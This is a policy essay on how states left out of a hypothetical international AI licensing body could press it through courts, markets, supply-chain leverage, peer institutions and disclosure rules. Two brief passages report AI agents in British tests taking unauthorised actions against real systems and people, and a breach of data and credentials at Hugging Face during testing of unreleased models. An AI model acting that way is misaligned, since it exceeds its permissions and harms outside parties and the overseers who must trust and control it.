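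Israel had also asked the Court to disqualify the prosecutor, Karim Khan, from the case. According to Assabeel (2026), 82 of the ICC's 125 member states voted in July 2026 to remove him from office over accusations of sexual misconduct, which he denies. Israel could not vote because it is not a member.

An AI charter could avoid some of these problems by specifying which outside states may complain and setting a deadline for the answer. It would also need to specify whether a complaint suspends the disputed decision, since Israel's challenge did not suspend the warrants.

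### American sanctions on the Court

The United States, which has not joined the ICC either, has used its economic power against the Court, sanctioning judges and prosecutors and then, in October 2026, the Court itself. ynet (2026) reported that the Court called this an attack on the rule of law, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened to put an end to the Court but hoped for a diplomatic solution. In the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*, representatives of the member states called for the sanctions to be withdrawn immediately.

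The United States punished the Court's judges, which is coercion in Grant and Keohane's terms. Israel instead put its argument to judges who could accept or reject it. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, the US sanctions lack a legitimate aim because the Court's statute already provides a way to challenge it. This is a persuasive defence of judicial independence, but Israel's long wait gives non-members some reason to doubt how well the procedure works.

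Coercion may still be more effective. In November 2026, ICC judges ended the investigation of American troops in Afghanistan, and prosecutors appealed (Sky News Arabia, 2026). This does not prove that American sanctions worked, since the prosecutor had already deprioritized that part of the investigation in 2021. The sanctions have also met resistance in the United States, where a judge ruled that they violated the constitutional right to free speech and extended protection to all Americans (Hurowitz, 2026).

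That same month, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that state consent and officials' immunity were of primary importance and that the ICC should not abuse its jurisdiction, according to Israelinfo (2026). If the United States and China later created a licensing body that claimed authority over countries that had never agreed to it, those countries could quote this statement.

### Where each grievance could go

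The refused developer and the state worried about a member's model would need different courts.

| Route | Refused developer | State worried about a member's model |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ case | Its government needs a treaty right to the trade and a member that accepts jurisdiction | Plausible claim, but the United States and China have not accepted general jurisdiction |
| ICJ advisory opinion | Weak, because states have no general duty to sell chips | Good chance of a useful statement on preventing harm, but too late to stop a particular run |
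| WTO case | Strong claim if the refusal protected members' companies; the United States could block a final ruling | No help, because trade rules do not require a government to stop training |
| Courts in a member state | Could get a refusal reconsidered where national law allows it | Depends on whether national law lets foreigners challenge the licence |
| Courts in the outside state | Could award damages, but not obtain chips | Could condemn the licence, but not pause training |
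| Standing under the charter | Could get the refusal reversed, if the founders agree | Could get training paused, if the reviewer has that power |

Only a complaint about a refusal could realistically reach a binding decision without the founders' help. An excluded state would do best to bring the case against a member that makes the goods and accepts WTO appeal arbitration, such as China for AI chips or the Netherlands, through the EU, for chipmaking equipment. The case would probably take more than a year. Even after losing, the member could lawfully refuse again if it followed a fairer procedure and found real security flaws.

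A state whose grievance is its exposure to risk may have the stronger moral case and a plausible legal one, but no court can compel the United States or China to stop. Its realistic option is an advisory opinion, which it would do better to seek before a dangerous licence is under consideration. If the General Assembly requested the opinion while governments were still negotiating the charter, it might arrive in time to influence the rules.

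## Market, peer and reputational pressure on the licensing body

Market, peer and reputational pressure require neither a judge nor a vote, which matters because no court is likely to stop a dangerous American or Chinese training run. These pressures work when enough people know what a power-wielder has done and refuse to buy from it, cooperate with it or think well of it.

| Mechanism | Sanction | Who can impose it | What they need to know |
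|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Lost sales, dearer capital, fewer sites for data centres | Customers, investors and host countries | Which companies hold licences, and how risky their models are |
| Peer | Refusal to share tests, recognise standards or help stop smuggling | AI institutes and other international organisations | The evidence behind a decision, in enough detail to judge it |
| Reputational | Loss of standing and goodwill | Governments, experts, the press and the public | What the body decided, and which accepted standard the decision broke |

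### Customers, investors and hosts

Excluded states could not boycott the licensing body, which sells nothing, has no shares and gets its money from its members. They would have to hurt the companies it licenses and hope those companies lobbied their own governments, as Airbus did in Europe after China held back aircraft orders.

Suppose the refused developer's government told its ministries and state-owned firms to stop buying American models. American companies would lose some revenue, and the country's officials would lose some of the best tools. Many customers would probably switch to Chinese models. But China also has a veto in the hypothetical body, so the boycott would mostly move money from one powerful member's companies to the other's. The American government might respond by approving the developer's chips. It might also press the council to license American models faster to help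 American firms win the customers back. Faster licensing would make things worse for a state worried about dangerous models.

A government could instead set safety conditions for selling in its market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Outside the EU, none had a binding rule requiring developers to have their models evaluated. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the sample were in binding law.

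Stricter laws might not change the models. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and write extra safety documents only for the countries that demand them, because building the model is the expensive part. The opposing argument is that the measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code makes its model safer for everyone. A worried state gains from conditions on sales only if the second argument is right. Even then, someone could steal the model, or its developer could lose control of it, before it went on sale.

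Some outside states own stakes in AI developers. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. A large investor can ask a developer about its risks in private, which most outsiders cannot do. But it also profits if a risky model succeeds, and if it sells its shares in protest, somebody else buys them. It has more influence when a company needs new money, because it could make a safety review a condition of investing.

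Countries with cheap electricity and land can also host data centres for licensed companies. In principle, a host could cut the power partway through a training run. The body could retaliate by refusing permits for replacement chips. If the chips needed regular approval to keep working, as Belfield discusses, their suppliers could also switch them off. Either side could ruin the investment, so a host would probably save this threat for a serious dispute and might use it only once.

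### Open-weight models as an exit option

An outside state would have more bargaining power if it could get good AI without the body's permission. Its best alternative in 2026 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download in the form of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models.

Estimates of how far these models lag behind the best closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. A Mozilla report found a four-month gap between Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and the Chinese models were much cheaper to use. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months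 on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests may be a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

Lags of this size would hardly matter to many businesses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The refused developer might therefore adapt one of them instead of spending $62 million on chips to train its own. A government defending its hospitals and power stations against hackers can less easily wait. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, and an attacker with a newer model could do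 a lot of damage in that time.

Running a downloaded model for many users also takes a lot of chips. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) notes that releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Most outside states have few machines that can do this. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, leaving roughly 10 percent for everyone else. A customer in an outside state who uses a Chinese model may well be running it on rented American hardware.

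In the hypothetical body, the supply of new open models would also depend on the council. Chinese developers would need a licence to release a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the council could refuse to let them publish the weights. Outside states would keep the models they had already downloaded, but if the frontier kept moving at its present pace, models four months behind when releases stopped would be 16 months behind a year later. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, which also train general-purpose models, would need a licence for a large run on members' chips.

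Exit would be much easier if China stayed outside the body and kept publishing open-weight models. That would help the refused developer, but a second supplier, like a rival licensor, would do little for a state worried about a member's model. Open weights could add to that state's worries, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied it.

### Chips, memory and minerals

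A country that supplies something the AI industry needs could threaten to withhold it. Few countries can do this, and most of those that can would be members.

| Input | Who controls it | Position in the hypothetical body |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for making the most advanced chips | The Netherlands, with essential optics from Germany | The Netherlands is a member; Germany might not be |
| Advanced processors | Taiwan | Applies the rules but has no vote |
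| Fast memory for AI chips | Mainly South Korea, then the United States | Both are members |
| Refined rare earths and gallium | China | Member |
| Cobalt | The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of it; China refines most of it | The Congo would probably be outside |

Taiwan has the strongest position of any government without a vote. If it delayed processor shipments, licensed companies would feel the effects within months. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, so it would have to choose its disputes with Washington carefully. Germany could do similar damage, since the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines. The founders would have strong reason to invite Germany early, and it would then no longer be an outside state.

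Critical minerals give poorer countries some hope of leverage. At the UN in September 2026, the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. According to Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, connected Africa's claim to a say in AI rules with its mineral wealth and its wish to process more of its minerals at home. In their summary, neither minister threatened to stop exports.

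The Congo showed that it can stop cobalt exports when it suspended them for nearly eight months in 2025 to raise the price, then replaced the ban with quotas. An embargo aimed at the licensing body would be harder to sustain because the Congolese government needs the revenue. Most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys rather than AI chips, so car makers would suffer before AI developers did. The embargo would also hurt Chinese refiners badly, which might draw Beijing's attention.

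The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten partners, including Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The founding declaration is not binding, and the paper summarises a policy discussion in which several participants doubted that the initiative had much to offer. Still, each mineral producer that joins makes it harder to organise a joint embargo against the United States.

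These pressures constrain negotiations but do not amount to accountability, and they would help a developer that was refused chips more than a state whose complaint is about risk. Members could settle a dispute over refused chips by supplying some, but they would be reluctant to stop a training run worth billions for the sake of one supplier.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Peer accountability needs a counterpart that understands the licensing body's work and has something the body wants. One candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign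 Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later. By November there were 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported.

Any state can join WAICO, whatever its political system. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the plans for WAICO with 14 other AI agreements and institutions a month before the agreement was signed. It found no established global organisation that combined such open membership with an agenda focused on development. The paper interprets WAICO as a case of dissatisfied states building a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. At the time, WAICO had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no settled budget or voting rules. The agreement has since specified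 how it will make decisions and admit members.

None of WAICO's announced tasks involves judging other organisations. It is supposed to help countries build AI skills, match those that need technology with those that have it, and support the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards as another task. Xinhua also reported that membership would not put unnecessary limits on any country's AI development. That promise makes it easier for governments to join, but it would be hard to reconcile with a demand that a licensing body be stricter.

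WAICO could still withhold two useful kinds of cooperation. Its members could refuse to recognise the licensing body's safety tests, so that a developer needed separate approval for 38 markets. They could also put less effort into stopping smugglers from moving AI chips through their ports. The body would need this help from countries that had no vote in it, and inspectors in its own member states could not easily replace a cooperative customs service abroad.

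China is the main obstacle to WAICO criticizing the licensing body. It proposed WAICO and hosts it in Shanghai, and it would have a veto in the hypothetical licensing body. If WAICO condemned the body for licensing a dangerous model, it would be condemning a decision China could have blocked. If China were left out of the licensing body, it would have strong reason to use WAICO as a platform for excluded states, but the criticism would then seem to come from a rival.

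Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. They also said it had no Western members and few African ones. The criticism about African membership seems harsh, since more than a third of the first signatories were African. Many governments also appear to be keeping their options open. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

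### Scientists and national testers

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more credibility as a neutral judge. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel presented its first annual report in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the first AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies and researchers.

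The panel could undermine a weak decision by publishing better evidence. If the licensing body called a type of model safe and the panel's report showed otherwise, governments and journalists would notice. However, the co-chairs have declined to recommend policies because they think this would politicise the evidence. The panel also has nothing the body needs that it could withhold, except perhaps its endorsement of the science. It reports yearly and publishes shorter briefs in between, including one on how well different governance instruments work. That brief would be a good place to examine a licensing body without telling governments what to do.

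Neither UN forum is guaranteed to continue. The panel has a three-year remit, and the General Assembly has authorised only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

National AI institutes are better placed to examine individual decisions because they employ people who test models. In July 2026, for example, the British institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests, with 19 such events in ten test runs. If Britain were an outside state, the licensing body would want its institute's results, and the institute could stop sharing them. Few other institutes have as much to withhold. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings.

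Such an institute could help the refused developer more easily than the worried state, because the developer controls its own data centre and can invite testers in. If they found the security adequate and published their reasons, the licensing body would have to answer a specific professional judgment, as Greenpeace had to when a certification body confirmed Shell's estimate of the oil in the Brent Spar. A company in a member state has no such reason to invite a foreign institute to test an unreleased model, and its government might forbid it. An outside institute can download and test an open-weight model, but only after its release.

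### What governments said at the UN

In September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a few countries or companies should not use safety to control who gets the technology. He had signed the WAICO agreement for Pakistan two months earlier.

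Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a broader demand, arguing that because AI will affect every state, its rules must be ones that "every State has had the opportunity to shape". This is close to Grant and Keohane's participation model. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had similarly said at the WAICO launch in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

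The states agreed that they should have a voice but disagreed about what to use it for. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any advance regulation of AI. Bangladesh wanted affordable access to the technology and help building skills.

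The refused developer's government would find many supporters in that forum, because most of these governments want better access to AI. A state that asked them to condemn a licence as too permissive would find it harder to win support. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government trying to get chips may hesitate to offend the countries that sell them, even if it privately shares the concern that a model is dangerous.

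### What disapproval would cost

Malaysia's years of criticism at the UN led the Antarctic Treaty members to release documents but not to give Malaysia a vote. An AI body could probably withstand similar criticism, though some of its members have more to lose than others.

China may be the most exposed to this pressure. Its officials have spent more than a year presenting it as the country that will not leave others out. The WAICO agreement commits the organisation to AI that is safe, fair and beneficial "for the benefit of all humanity", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). If China then helped to run a twelve-member body that refused chips to WAICO members, those governments could cite that promise against it. They might also lose interest in WAICO, which China clearly values, since its legislature ratified the agreement in November,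 less than four months after the signing, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Critics could also quote South Korea, another of the five named founders. In September, President Lee Jae Myung proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would be excluded from AI's fundamental benefits. A Korean delegate who later voted to refuse chips without a good reason would have trouble explaining the vote to other governments and possibly to Korean voters.

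The United States has less to fear from a bad reputation at the UN, and its recent treatment of the International Criminal Court suggests that it will accept a lot of criticism to get its way. But it wants foreign customers and partners. After Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, many Pax Silica signatories sought reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Disapproval from countries that buy American technology could therefore hurt the United States, though disapproval from countries that buy little would matter much less.

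The licensing body would need goodwill if it ever asked the Security Council to make its limits binding on every state. Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, so even if all five permanent members agreed, they would need four of the ten elected members, some of which would probably be outside states. Those four could demand a complaints procedure in exchange for their votes. This would again be bargaining, but every outside state could use the procedure.

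### Secret licences and what to disclose

Outsiders can only punish a licensing body for decisions they know about. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a classified process for deciding which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can voluntarily give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but a licensing body might well adopt the same secrecy. If the body classified a licence on national security grounds, an official who told an outside government about it might be committing a crime.

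Secrecy would weaken each form of pressure. A customer who did not know that a company had won its licence over the objections of the body's own staff would have no reason to switch. A foreign institute could not check tests it had never seen. A diplomat who accused the body of recklessness could not cite the decision in question, so the body could deny the charge without producing evidence.

Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise complained that outsiders can see little of how developers manage risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish. One participant found this more alarming because OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models had recently breached internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident and the British test results show that a model can affect people outside the laboratory before its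 release, so disclosure at release would come too late for them.

The participants suggested separating what the public should see from what only institutions and evaluators should see. The licensing body could publish some information without revealing how to build or misuse a model.

| What to publish | When | How outsiders could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, the approximate size of the run and its start date | At least two weeks before training | Ask the member's government questions and alert customers |
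| Whether staff objected, the general type of danger and each member's vote | With the decision | Identify the governments that overrode a warning |
| A security grade for every applicant, approved or refused | With the decision | Compare refused outsiders with licensed insiders |
| The number of pauses, incidents and failed inspections | Every three months | Judge whether the body enforces its own rules |

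The security grades would help the refused developer most. Suppose the body graded data centres from one to five and gave the developer's a three. If members' companies with the same grade regularly got permits, the developer's government would have good evidence of favouritism without seeing any company's floor plans. If no applicant with a three had ever succeeded, the government would learn that the refusal was probably fair.

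This information would be enough for reputational pressure and for most customers. Peer review needs more, because an institute cannot judge a safety test from a one-line description. The body would have to show the full results in confidence to a few qualified evaluators, including some from outside states, and let them publish their conclusion. Members could reasonably object to an evaluator with close ties to a competing developer, but they would have much less reason to object to every evaluator.

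### Who gains from outside pressure

The best reason to expect results is that the three kinds of pressure can reinforce one another, so none has to be strong enough to defeat a great power alone. For example, an institute might find a flaw in a licence, governments might cite the finding at the UN, and customers might question the company about it. Open-weight models make customers' threat to switch more believable than it was when no good alternative existed, and China has put its reputation at stake through WAICO.

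Some concessions to one state would also help others. If a large buyer such as India persuaded the body to publish its decisions, a smaller state such as Togo could read them too. Poorer states benefited in the same way when the EU suspended its aviation charge for every airline on a route. Small countries can improve their chances by demanding general rules, because the body cannot easily publish criteria for one country and withhold them from another.

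The main reason for pessimism is that the body could satisfy powerful outsiders one at a time. It could admit Germany for its optics industry, approve chips for a Gulf state that invests in American developers, and sign a minerals agreement with the Congo. The coalition would lose a strong member with each deal, and the remaining countries would have smaller markets, fewer experts and nothing the industry urgently needs. Members could prevent this by jointly refusing separate deals, but a government whose companies need chips now would be under great pressure to accept one.

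Separate deals also do nothing about excluded states' complaint about risk. Every chip permit granted to quiet a critic adds to the places where someone can train or run a powerful model. Countries without a deal would still be exposed to any accident, and the governments that had received chips would have less reason to complain on their behalf.

The pessimistic view seems more accurate for chips, which the body can hand out by country, and the optimistic one for information, which is hard to withhold once published. Outside states with little money and no scarce minerals would do better to campaign for a public register of licences before seeking a share of the chips. A register would not stop a dangerous training run, but it would let them find out about the run before it began.
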